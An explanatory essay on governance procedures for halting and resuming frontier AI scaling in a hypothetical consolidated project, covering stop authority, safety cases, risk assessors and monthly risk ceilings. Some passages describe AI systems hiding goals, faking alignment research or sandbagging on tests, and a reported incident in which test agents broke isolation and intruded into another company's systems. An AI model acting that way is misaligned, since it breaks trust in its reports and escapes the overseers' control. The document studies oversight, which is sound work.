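# Who decides to hold or resume scaling inside a consolidated AI project

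## What is decided, and in what kind of project

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. As of late 2026, private companies build them, mostly in the United States and some in China, and each company largely decides for itself when to train a stronger one. Scaling means making frontier models more capable through more computing power, better algorithms or research that AI systems do themselves. A hold is a decision to stop scaling at a given level of capability while people continue to use, study and secure existing models. Resumption is a decision to permit the next step in scaling after a hold.

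Some writers and politicians want governments to take more control of frontier AI development. The most extreme version is a consolidated project, in which one organisation, or several under one authority, does all the permitted frontier development in a country or group of countries. That authority, rather than competing firms, would then decide when to stop and restart scaling.

No country or group of countries has a consolidated AI project. The only evidence on how one would decide whether to hold or resume scaling comes from published proposals, precedents in nuclear weapons, biology and emergency law, and events of 2026 in which governments and AI companies faced parts of the same problem.

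### Why stop partway

The usual argument for a hold concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system's goals and behaviour to match what people intend. Nobody knows how to do this for superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project, a US research nonprofit, defined superintelligence for Lawfare in August 2026 as AI that is better than the best humans at everything while also being faster and cheaper. Advocates of a hold want to stop scaling at a lower level, where models can do much of the research on alignment but cannot yet escape human control.

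*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, gives the most detailed version of the idea and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Models at the level of top human experts would be similar enough to today's that current alignment methods might roughly work on them. The arrangement's safety depends instead on control, meaning that people contain the models whatever the models' goals turn out to be. The data centres would have so little bandwidth that copying a model out over the network would take decades. Guards would search people for storage drives, AI systems from other companies and countries would watch everything the models did, and testers would keep attacking the defences. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence.

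The scheme requires that models become really useful for alignment research at a lower capability level than the one at which containment fails. If the gap between these thresholds is wide, a hold placed inside it could allow a great deal of research. If it is narrow, or if the thresholds come in the wrong order, no level is both useful and safe. Nobody has measured either threshold. Alexander himself also raises a bootstrapping problem. Models that are not fully aligned might fake the research, so the project would first have to make them trustworthy enough to do it.

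Some arguments for a hold don't rely on any of this. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue for a worldwide halt until the field has justified confidence that it can continue without catastrophic risk. They think that might take decades.

On either view the date of resumption matters as much as the hold itself, because a hold carries more risk the longer it lasts. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander lists the collapse of the agreement as the first risk. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, lapsed in 2026 after a suspension in 2023, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The second risk is cheating. He assumes that a country could hide about 1.5 percent of its AI chips and would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. The figure in the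 scenario itself is about 1 percent, according to *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the text (Hamamoto, 2026). Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a small cluster can train a dangerous model, inspectors cannot find every cluster.

A failed hold may leave things worse than before it began. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times more computing power might make AI research about three times faster, and a hundred times more might make it ten times faster. These are guesses, but they imply that if countries keep building data centres during an agreement that later breaks down, the race will resume at a faster pace than before.

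### Four decisions

"The pause" involves at least four separate choices, and a body well suited to making one of them may be badly suited to making another.

Starting a hold is often urgent, because someone who sees a worrying result, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, has to act before the evidence is complete. The main harm from a mistaken hold is delay, as long as someone can lift it.

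Deciding to extend a hold takes longer than deciding to start one. The people who started it, or their successors, review whether the reasons for it still apply. They have more evidence than was available at the start, but more interests have also formed around the hold.

Permitting one further step is a narrower decision. The project asks to do one stated thing, such as training one model up to a stated level, and the restriction stays in force for everything else. Because the request is specific, those who decide can demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step keeps risk below a stated level. They can also take advice from a technical assessor, a person or body inside or outside the project that estimates a model's risks for them. A project can set checkpoints in advance, where development stops unless someone with authority approves the next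 step.

Ending a hold is the largest of these decisions because the project no longer needs permission for each step of scaling. The deciders have no single training run to assess, and nobody is guaranteed a later chance to object. A hold can also end by accident, if the project treats permission for one step as permission for the rest or if a deadline passes while the deciders are still arguing.

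None of the four decisions covers how models are used. During a hold, a project might still practise internal deployment, using a model for its own research or for government work without releasing it to the public. That use can grow very fast. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising *AI 2040*, describe a mid-2030s pause during which the population of expert-level AIs doubles once or twice a year.

### Two errors, and what happens if nobody decides

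If those who control a hold resume scaling too early, the project may build something that it can neither align nor contain, and there may be no second attempt. If they hold too long, people go without cures and wealth that better models might have brought, and the hold may collapse before anyone has used the time well.

An example with invented figures shows the trade-off between resuming too early and holding too long. Suppose that resuming today carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and that another year of research would cut this to 7 percent. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance of the hold collapsing during that year into an uncontrolled race, which carries a 50 percent risk. The total risk of waiting is then 0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 50, or about 9.2 percent, slightly lower than the risk of resuming. If the research would cut the risk only to 9 percent, the total for waiting is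 about 11 percent and resuming is better. With these numbers, waiting a year is safer only if research cuts the risk below about 7.9 percent, a reduction of about a fifth. The calculation ignores the benefits that people forgo while they wait, and the option of waiting again a year later.

In practice nobody knows these inputs, and well-informed people estimate them very differently. Six people spent months writing *AI 2040* together, yet Hamamoto reports that they disagreed widely on how likely misaligned AI is to take over if the leading American company slows down only briefly. Their estimates ranged from about 20 percent to about 70 percent. When estimates differ this much, the decision to hold or resume scaling can depend on who makes it.

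It also makes deadlock likely, and the default rule determines what happens if nobody decides. If a hold lapses on 1 January unless the board renews it, scaling resumes when the board deadlocks, but if the hold lasts until the board votes to end it, deadlock prolongs the hold. The default matters more where the board needs a supermajority, such as two thirds, because a minority can then block a decision.

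### Who would hold formal authority

A national project is a consolidated project under one government. In a state-run version, a public agency employs the researchers and owns the computers. Formal authority would run from the agency's director up to the head of government, within any limits set by the legislature. In a contractor-run version, companies do the work under government direction. The government could order a hold through its contracts or through legislation, but the people who understood the models would work for the companies. The contract would have to specify whether a company could stop scaling on its own initiative.

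A consortium answers to more than one state. Its members might jointly own a single laboratory, an idea often called "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. A council of member governments would then hold formal authority. Alternatively, the members might leave separate developers in place and regulate them jointly, and formal authority would lie with national regulators who had agreed to act together.

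Putting AI development under one authority appeals to people who want to be able to stop it. Barnett and Scher count a centralised ability to put safeguards in place among the advantages of a US national project. They still rate the project's risks of losing control of AI, war and harmful political lock-in as high, because they picture it racing other countries for dominance. For a coordinated worldwide halt, they rate the risks of losing control and war as low and the risk of lock-in as medium. These ratings are the judgement of Barnett and Scher, who favour the halt.

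### Plans A to D

The AI Futures Project sorts the possible courses for the United States into lettered plans, and other writers have begun to use the letters. Nick Marsh set out the plans in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the project's blog, before *AI 2040* appeared. He complained that people argue over institutions, such as a Manhattan Project or a CERN for AI, without saying how a country would get into or out of one. Marsh also called Plan B "burn the lead", meaning to spend a technical lead on safety research, but *AI 2040* uses that name for Plan C. The table follows *AI 2040* as Hamamoto reports it.

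| Plan | What happens | Who could order a hold | Time from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify | Governments acting jointly | About 6 years | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI work and spends the added lead on safety | The US president | 2 to 3 years | 8–15% |
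| C | The leading US company spends part of its lead on safety | That company | About 1.1 years | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | Each company, for itself alone | About 1 year | 25–50% |

The times are one author's medians, and he has little confidence in the exact figures, but they show roughly how long anyone would have to deliberate. Another plan, Plan S, is an indefinite international halt. In reply to a reader, an AI Futures Project author called it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

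Only Plan B produces a national project in the full sense. In that branch of the scenario, the major American laboratories merge their staff, computers and algorithms into one project that ultimately answers to the president. Marsh ranks Plan B well below Plan A, partly because it concentrates power.

Under Plan A, existing American and Chinese firms stay separate and go on training and selling models under a joint regime of states. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the scenario's goal as "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely", and its authors have told a critic that they do not propose to nationalise AI companies. Plan A is therefore a consortium only in the looser sense that separate developers share rules.

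### A hold that lasts five years

Plan A is still the best worked example of a long hold, and its timetable contains all four decisions. By Hamamoto's account, the United States proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. All new training runs stop while inspectors from each side count the other's chips, but companies may keep running existing models. Research restarts in 2030 under published rules. Over the next five years, governments permit scaling within the human range. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes the mechanism as a moving ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and rate. In 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, scaling stops again. Alignment research follows until 2040, when regulators gradually loosen the requirements and careful progress towards superintelligence begins.

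These dates were chosen to tell a story. Without the deal, the scenario would have reached superintelligence in 2030. Alexander says the quick move to superintelligence in 2040 is "just for narrative flow", and that if the trusted AIs of that year wanted until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

In the *AI 2040* scenario, people hand institutions and equipment over to AI systems around 2040 until humans could no longer shut everything down if they wanted to. Alexander says the handover includes control of nuclear weapons, and that the AIs then advise on the pace of what follows. Humans therefore cannot reverse the last resumption they decide for themselves. *AI 2040* leaves that decision to "regulators" and gives no procedure for making it.

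### The argument over nationalisation in 2026

American policy in late 2026 is far from creating a consolidated AI project. The nearest official programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Under it, the Department of Energy and the national laboratories are to build a shared platform for scientific data, with companies and universities as partners. Such a partnership gives the government access to AI, but not authority over when companies train it.

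Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies, and senior Trump administration officials have reportedly held preliminary talks with firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic about the government taking shares or a portion of profits. Adam Thierer describes and opposes both ideas in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft", and argues that either would have officials rather than markets choose which firms and technical approaches survive. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation.

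In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman takes the other side. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction controlled by a handful of oligarchs he considers untrustworthy. He writes that people outside the laboratories cannot tell whether the insiders who warn of extinction are describing a real danger or inflating a bubble.

However, authority over scaling can be separate from ownership. A government with half the shares in one company could perhaps stop that company's next training run, but it would need another power to stop a run at a rival in which it held no shares. A regulator with no shares in either company could stop both runs if a statute allowed it.

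## Who may start a hold

A project can let many people start a hold but only a few end one, because a mistaken hold mostly causes delay, while a mistaken resumption may be impossible to undo.

In a hypothetical project with 500 technical staff, each person has a 1 percent chance each year of badly misjudging the evidence, independently of the others. If any of them can halt a training run, the project should expect about five false alarms a year. If any of them could restart scaling, there would be a 99 percent chance that at least one would wrongly do so during the year.

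False alarms do little harm only if they are short. Five one-hour halts take up less than 0.1 percent of the year, but five week-long halts take up almost 10 percent, and managers who lose that much time will probably start discouraging people from raising alarms. A project that lets anyone stop it therefore needs a way to dismiss false alarms quickly.

Aviation regulators already ground aircraft quickly and return them to service slowly. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, recounts how they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. China acted on 11 March, Europe on 12 March and the United States on 13 March, and none had to persuade the others first. The American order lasted until November 2020, and even then each aircraft needed specified repairs before it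 could fly.

Spreading the power to stop also makes it more likely that someone will use it when the danger is real. If ten people see a warning sign and each has a 30 percent chance of acting on it, the chance that at least one acts is 97 percent. But this is true only if each person decides independently, and people in a crowd often wait for one another. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. As Perez describes it, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone may use, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to press the button. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents are weak evidence of whether the campaign worked, but the first shows that people may not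 use a power they have.

### One alarm in a US project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, worked out how staff could halt a project run by the US government. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. She drew on interviews with AI safety and governance specialists, and took no position on whether the government should centralise development.

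In her design, any member of the technical staff, however junior, can halt a training run at once. The grounds include signs that the model is pursuing goals of its own, trying to break out of its training environment or becoming persuasive enough to manipulate its overseers. Stopping a run is technically simple, but getting permission takes time, so she wants a single point of contact who carries out the halt when a staff member asks for it. Senior staff would take turns in the post and, while on duty, would have no dealings with the model, so that it could not talk them out of acting.

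Suppose an engineer sees a model in training send requests to a computer outside its test environment at 2 a.m. She calls the contact, who stops the run at 2.10. By 3.10 she has to send a written justification to the team that checks whether the project is following its safety rules and the team that estimates how much risk it is running. A senior manager must also approve any halt longer than an hour. If the teams find that a colleague had left a network setting open and the model was following an ordinary instruction, the run can restart early that morning. If they find the threat credible, they alert the project's board and a designated official in the executive branch by about 7 a.m. The board then has the final say on whether to extend the halt or resume training.

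Hastings-Woodhouse offers these intervals as examples and leaves open some points that a real project would have to settle. For instance, she doesn't say what happens at 3.10 if no senior manager answers the phone. An unanswered call can end a justified halt if the run restarts by default, but if the run stays off, requiring approval does little to limit a mistaken or malicious halt.

It is also unclear who may restart the run after a short halt. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical teams to bring the board a safety case before training resumes, and she suggests that resuming after a pause might need a supermajority. If this procedure applied to every halt, the misread network setting in the example could delay the project by days or weeks. She also wants staff to resolve concerns below board level where they can, which suggests that the full procedure is for serious cases. But then managers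 with deadlines to meet will dismiss some of the alarms. She warns them against hastily patching a model's bad behaviour, because such fixes can teach it to deceive.

The single contact is also a weak point, because a contact who is ill, unreachable or afraid of the project's director could block every halt. But a human contact can check who is calling. Perez cites a case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A project could keep that check and make a blocked halt less likely by having two contacts on duty, either of whom could act.

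Hastings-Woodhouse would get the news to the top quickly by borrowing from CRITIC, a system US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department runs drills that aim for delivery in under ten minutes.

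### Requests instead of halts

An insider, such as a foreign agent or an employee who opposes the project, could sabotage a run by stopping it at a critical moment and claiming to have seen something alarming. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the one-hour limit reduces this risk. But someone could still raise a new alarm each time the run restarted, so a project would also need a rule on repeated halts.

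She also describes an alternative in which staff could only request a pause, and the compliance or risk team would have to review the request within a short period. Reviewers could reject malicious and mistaken requests before they interrupt training, but the model would keep training while they decide. That delay could matter in a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves itself to far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. She calls this possibility speculative but not thoroughly rebutted, and concludes that the most risk-averse policy is to let all staff halt a run immediately.

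However, an AI system that became uncontrollable within minutes might also leave an engineer too little time to notice the problem and make a phone call, while a danger that took weeks to develop would leave plenty of time for a review. The choice between halts and requests therefore matters most for dangers that develop over roughly the time a review takes, and nobody knows how common those would be.

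California's oil refineries use a version of the request system. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, but only the qualified operator in charge of a unit can order one. Perez explains that process plants need trained people to shut them down because an abrupt stop can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release. That reason hardly applies to a training run, since developers routinely save copies of the model during training and can restart from the latest one. The risk of sabotage is a better argument for using requests in an AI project than the danger of stopping.

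### Halts from the top, and halts set off by tests

The president might learn of some dangers before staff do, such as a rival state so alarmed by the project that it is preparing an attack. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the president order an immediate halt without anyone else's agreement. For security, she would keep the data centres disconnected from outside networks, which rules out a remote off switch. The president would therefore have to give the order through the person in the project who holds pause authority, so halts ordered by the president and halts started by staff would depend on the same post.

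A failed safety test can also start a hold, without anyone choosing to raise an alarm. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain work whenever a model fails. The developer would then notify its competitors, which would pause related work too. Researchers would study the capability and put precautions in place, and work would resume only once the models met set safety thresholds. The paper describes versions of this scheme that range from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to test and pause. It identifies antitrust law as a major obstacle, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. A project with no domestic competitors would largely avoid that problem.

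If a failed test can start a hold, employees don't have to accuse their own project of being dangerous. But tests find only what their designers thought to look for, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that models may deliberately underperform on them. She recommends requiring staff to report a capability at a level well below the one at which work must stop, so that people have some warning. Letting staff start a hold would still be useful for dangers that no test covers.

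### Stop cords, refusals and dissent panels

Hastings-Woodhouse supports her design with examples from other industries. The closest is Toyota, where anyone on the production line who suspects a quality or safety problem can pull a cord to stop production while people deal with it. An AI project should expect more contested alarms than a car factory. Car workers can usually inspect the suspect part and agree on whether it is faulty, but two AI researchers could disagree about whether the same odd behaviour is dangerous.

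Stop-work authority, common in construction and manufacturing, lets employees refuse hazardous work without fear of punishment. The US Supreme Court recognised a related right in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), for workers who reasonably fear death or serious injury. As Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges, this right lets a person stop only their own work. Even if it applied to a dangerous training run, it would protect an engineer who refused to take part but would not stop colleagues from continuing the run.

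The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a slower procedure, called the Differing Professional Opinions process, for staff who disagree with the agency on a technical matter. A three-person panel reviews the case, ideally with members who have relevant expertise and sit outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can appeal the panel's decision. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers this to channels that only make leaders aware of a complaint, because the panel has to try to resolve the disagreement. She would also let employees stay anonymous by having a surrogate speak for them.

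A panel would be far too slow for the engineer at 2 a.m. It better suits a researcher who thinks the project's tests are too weak or that the project lifted the last halt too soon. A project could use the halt to gain time and the panel to settle any disputes that remain after the halt ends.

Other industries also provide evidence on misuse and failure to act. Perez reports that one British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. The average delay was about 19 minutes per alarm, which a railway can tolerate. On modern trains, an alarm between stations alerts the driver, who chooses where to stop, so a prank does not necessarily halt the train in a tunnel.

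Pilots make the opposite mistake of continuing when they should stop. Airline rules require them to abandon an unstable landing approach and go around, yet they do so in only about 3 percent of such cases, despite having training, clear authority and clear instructions. AI researchers would often be less sure of what they were seeing, so they might be even more reluctant to stop. Airlines have responded to similar problems by training junior crew members to speak up, and an AI project could do the same through regular drills.

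### Protection from retaliation

People are less likely to raise an alarm if they could lose their job for it. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that fear of retaliation has often kept federal employees from using dissent channels, even though most agencies formally prohibit retaliation. The US Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower complaints, calls the legal protection for people who use these channels "untested".

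A 2013 law protects employees of government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". That standard suits an existing hazard, such as a leaking pipe, better than a model that might become dangerous after more training. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. She also proposes that Congress add dissent channels to the whistleblower statutes.

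According to Perez, California and Connecticut forbid frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Staff can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The laws' wording is close to that of the 2013 contractor law, and staff may have the same difficulty proving a danger that has not yet appeared.

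A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard such cases can be to judge. It followed an incident that Perez recounts from that July. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate.

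By 1 October, Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) had covered reports that OpenAI had removed members of its safety staff. On 9 October the company confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

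Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. They also said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

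The public evidence does not settle who is right. Staff can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work, and an employer can use a real breach as a pretext. The state laws might not have helped in a case like Korbak's, because METR is not among the recipients that Perez lists. A government project would have many more secrets than OpenAI, so it could more easily find a breach to punish, and its staff would find it harder to seek outside support. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the OpenAI dismissals, twenty House Democrats asked chief executive Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's model pause until independent oversight existed. Members of Congress could hardly write such a letter about a classified dispute unless someone had the right to tell them about it.

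### Stopping in law and in practice

Perez argues that talk of a "kill switch" hides most of what a working stop requires. He divides the problem into four dimensions:

- **Technical affordances:** what people can physically interrupt, how quickly, and with what side effects.
- **Interruption authority:** who may stop what, under what conditions and over whose objection.
- **Epistemic triggers:** what evidence is enough to justify a stop.
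- **Epistemic standing:** whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a stop.

Hastings-Woodhouse grants the authority to start a hold broadly, since a junior engineer's suspicion is enough to stop a run. But she gives it only to people inside the project, and in July 2026 it was an outside company that noticed the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. A project would need some way for the victim of such an intrusion to trigger a halt.

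A hold also becomes technically harder once a model is in use. Instructions that an agent has already sent may still take effect after someone stops the model, and the agent's software can restart on another server. Perez identifies six places where people can interrupt an agent, from the model itself to the electricity supply. Different companies usually control them. A consolidated project might control most of them, which would make a full stop easier to coordinate. Its staff would still need authority over internal deployment as well as training.

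Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded 1,400 incidents. Perez set aside 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. In 340 of the 972, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the technology or the legal authority for it was missing.

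Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers carried out most of the 241 stops that occurred. Built-in technical cutoffs accounted for only 32. Overall, authority was missing more often than technology, but among systems that act over several steps with little supervision, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. These systems most resemble the models that a frontier project would use for research.

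The coding involved a lot of judgement. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in about 80 percent of incidents on what had stopped a system, and in about 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. He also checked 24 difficult cases where the models had agreed, and changed the coding in five.

Even if every incident were coded perfectly, we could learn little from the database about how often a frontier project would fail to stop. It contains reported harms, mostly from deployed products, and many involve deepfakes, misinformation or biased decisions. If an engineer halted a secret training run before it did any damage, the case would probably never enter the database. The 80 percent figure also includes systems that their owners withdrew after the harm was complete. It is therefore not the failure rate of attempts to stop AI, and it cannot show whether giving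 junior staff the power to halt a run would help. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped, but few systems in the database were capable of resisting.

Perez's survey of existing rules is more directly useful to someone designing a project. He examined forty instruments, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stops, and only three of those apply to an AI system while it is running. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or something similar, but gives no public authority the power to use it.

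Company policies also leave room for interpretation. In its safety framework, OpenAI commits to halting further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" risk level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached that level for cybersecurity. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued developing it.

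None of the forty instruments fully specifies when a system may start again. When the US government made Anthropic cut off access to two models in June 2026, the company restored it in stages after fixing a security flaw, but no statute set out that process. Perez proposes that every emergency stop order state its reasons and expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. The order should also specify the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the operator has met them.

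## Who judges the evidence for resuming

Existing rules hardly cover how a stopped AI system may start again, so a consolidated project would have to write its own. It would need to decide what evidence is enough to lift a hold, who judges it, and who carries the burden of proof. When nobody knows whether the next model is safe, scaling resumes if critics have to show that it is dangerous, but the hold continues if the project has to show that it is safe.

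Hastings-Woodhouse puts the burden of proof on the technical teams that want to scale, who must bring the board a safety case. If they cannot make one, either because the model is unsafe or because nobody yet knows how to show that it is safe, the project does not scale further. She borrows this approach from nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, and it does not license a commercial plant without an emergency plan. The board she proposes would set similar limits for AI models, perhaps with a lower tolerance for irreversible loss of control than for other harms.

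Reactor designers can calculate such a figure because they understand how the parts of a reactor fail, but AI developers have no comparable account of why a model behaves as it does. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions that a thorough understanding of a model's internal workings and mathematical proofs of safety might fill the gap. But she concludes that someone may be able to train very advanced models before watertight cases for them are possible, so she expects pauses to be necessary. Under her rule, a hold could last as long as the missing research takes, and she does not claim to know how long that is.

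### Four checkpoints

In her design the project presents a safety case at four points in the life of each model:

1. before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data;
2. after pre-training and before post-training, in which developers tune the model for particular skills and add safety features;
3. before internal deployment, which the board could approve for some purposes and refuse for others;
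4. before each new permission, such as access to more data, more computers or outside systems.

Before pre-training, the model does not exist, so the evidence comes from its predecessors and from forecasts of what more computing power will add. The safety case is therefore at its weakest, but stopping also costs least. Before internal deployment, staff can test the finished model. By the time they consider giving it new permissions, they have watched it work, though it has also had chances to do harm. A board might approve pre-training because it expects later checkpoints to catch any problem. It would then be relying on tests that a capable model might pass dishonestly, and it would find it harder to refuse a model on which the project had already spent a lot of money.

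A hold on scaling stops the project before pre-training, but the checkpoints on internal deployment and permissions still matter during the hold. The project could otherwise speed up automated research, which also counts as scaling, by giving an existing model more computers and wider permissions.

Rules that count only computing power have a similar gap, because better algorithms can make a model more capable on the same computers. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers to use effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms, to decide when staff must report to the project's leaders. In 2025, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it rose fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it rose sixfold.

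She also wants the project to develop tests for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, such as guiding an amateur through making and using a biological weapon. Many existing tests measure much weaker abilities. If it became clear that the project could not develop reliable tests in time, she would treat that as a reason to pause.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

The people who build a model know the most about it, but they also want to see it run. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that they write the safety case and two other teams check it. The same two teams would receive the engineer's written justification after an emergency halt.

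An internal audit team would check that staff follow the safety rules, and look for ways the rules could fail even if everyone followed them. A model that behaves well in tests may be hiding its goals, so the auditors would try to break the project's alignment methods, as a stress-testing team at Anthropic does. Federal agencies already have inspectors general, who can demand records and issue subpoenas, but their offices probably lack people who understand AI well enough. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the project, like the one for the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

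A separate risk-monitoring team estimates how likely each bad outcome would be if the project passed the next checkpoint. It also forecasts the risk several steps ahead, but it does not decide whether the project should continue.

The reasoning behind that restriction comes from the regulation of hazardous chemicals. In a 1983 report that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, the US National Research Council distinguished risk assessment, which describes a danger as accurately as possible, from risk management, which weighs the danger against the cost of preventing it. Risk management involves value judgements. When people blur the two tasks, their views about what is worth doing can distort their estimate of the danger, and others have less reason to trust that estimate.

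Suppose expert estimates of the risk from a training run range from 1 to 5 percent, and the project's director thinks a rival will win unless training resumes. If the director also produces the official estimate, they can report 1 percent and never have to argue that a 5 percent risk is worth taking.

The council did not go as far as recommending separate staff for the two tasks, because it feared that the two groups would communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse does recommend separate teams, because the stakes are so high and rivalry between states could distort the estimates. She proposes weekly meetings so that the teams keep sharing information. Her argument is strongest for a secret project, where few outsiders could check the official estimate.

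A separate team would still bring its own values and assumptions, since it has to choose which outcomes to count and how seriously to take arguments it cannot test. The choice of assessors also affects the answer. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and familiarity with those ideas strongly predicted how people saw the risk.

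### A ceiling on monthly risk

Another proposal, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), would have several outside assessors judge the evidence. It describes four ways for the US government to slow frontier development. Three restrict things an auditor can count or look up. The government could pause all frontier training, reserve minimum shares of computing power for outside customers and published safety research, or bar companies from using their newest models for AI research. The fourth limits risk directly. The group thinks this option would work best if the government did it well, but that it needs the most preparation.

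The government would appoint several independent assessors and give each of them employee-level access to every frontier company. Each assessor would estimate the risk from each company's operations over a stated future period. A company's official figure would be a weighted average of these estimates, with the same weights used for every company, and the company would have to keep its figure below a ceiling. As an example, the group suggests a ceiling of about 1 percent existential risk per company per month, meaning the risk that humanity permanently loses control of its future and possibly dies out.

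The weight given to each assessor's estimate can decide whether the company may continue. Suppose three assessors put next month's risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 3 percent. With equal weights, the average is about 1.2 percent, and the company is over the ceiling. If the most optimistic assessor gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, the average is just under 1 percent, and the company can continue. The government should therefore fix the weights before it sees any estimates. Using the same weights for every company offers some protection against favouritism, but a consolidated project has no second developer to compare it with.

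The 1 percent figure comes from a rough calculation. The group supposes that, at full speed, companies would take 18 months to go from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It guesses that regulation could reduce this to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Three companies running for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries an independent 1 percent risk, the chance of getting through all of them safely is 0.99 to the 54th power, or about 58 percent, which leaves a total risk of about 42 percent.

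The same ceiling gives very different totals for a single project:

| Arrangement | Monthly risk per developer | Months | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies | 1% | 18 | 42% |
| One project | 1% | 18 | 17% |
| One project | 2.8% | 18 | 40% |
| One project | 1% | 60 | 45% |

A government that applied the 1 percent monthly ceiling to a single project would cut the total risk over 18 months to about 17 percent. If it kept the 40 percent total instead, the project could run a risk of about 2.8 percent a month. That is more than each company would run in an uncontrolled race, where a 75 percent total spread over 54 company-months comes to about 2.5 percent a month per company. Officials could describe either rule as keeping the old standard. Before they carry over a monthly ceiling, they have to decide how much total risk they accept and over what period.

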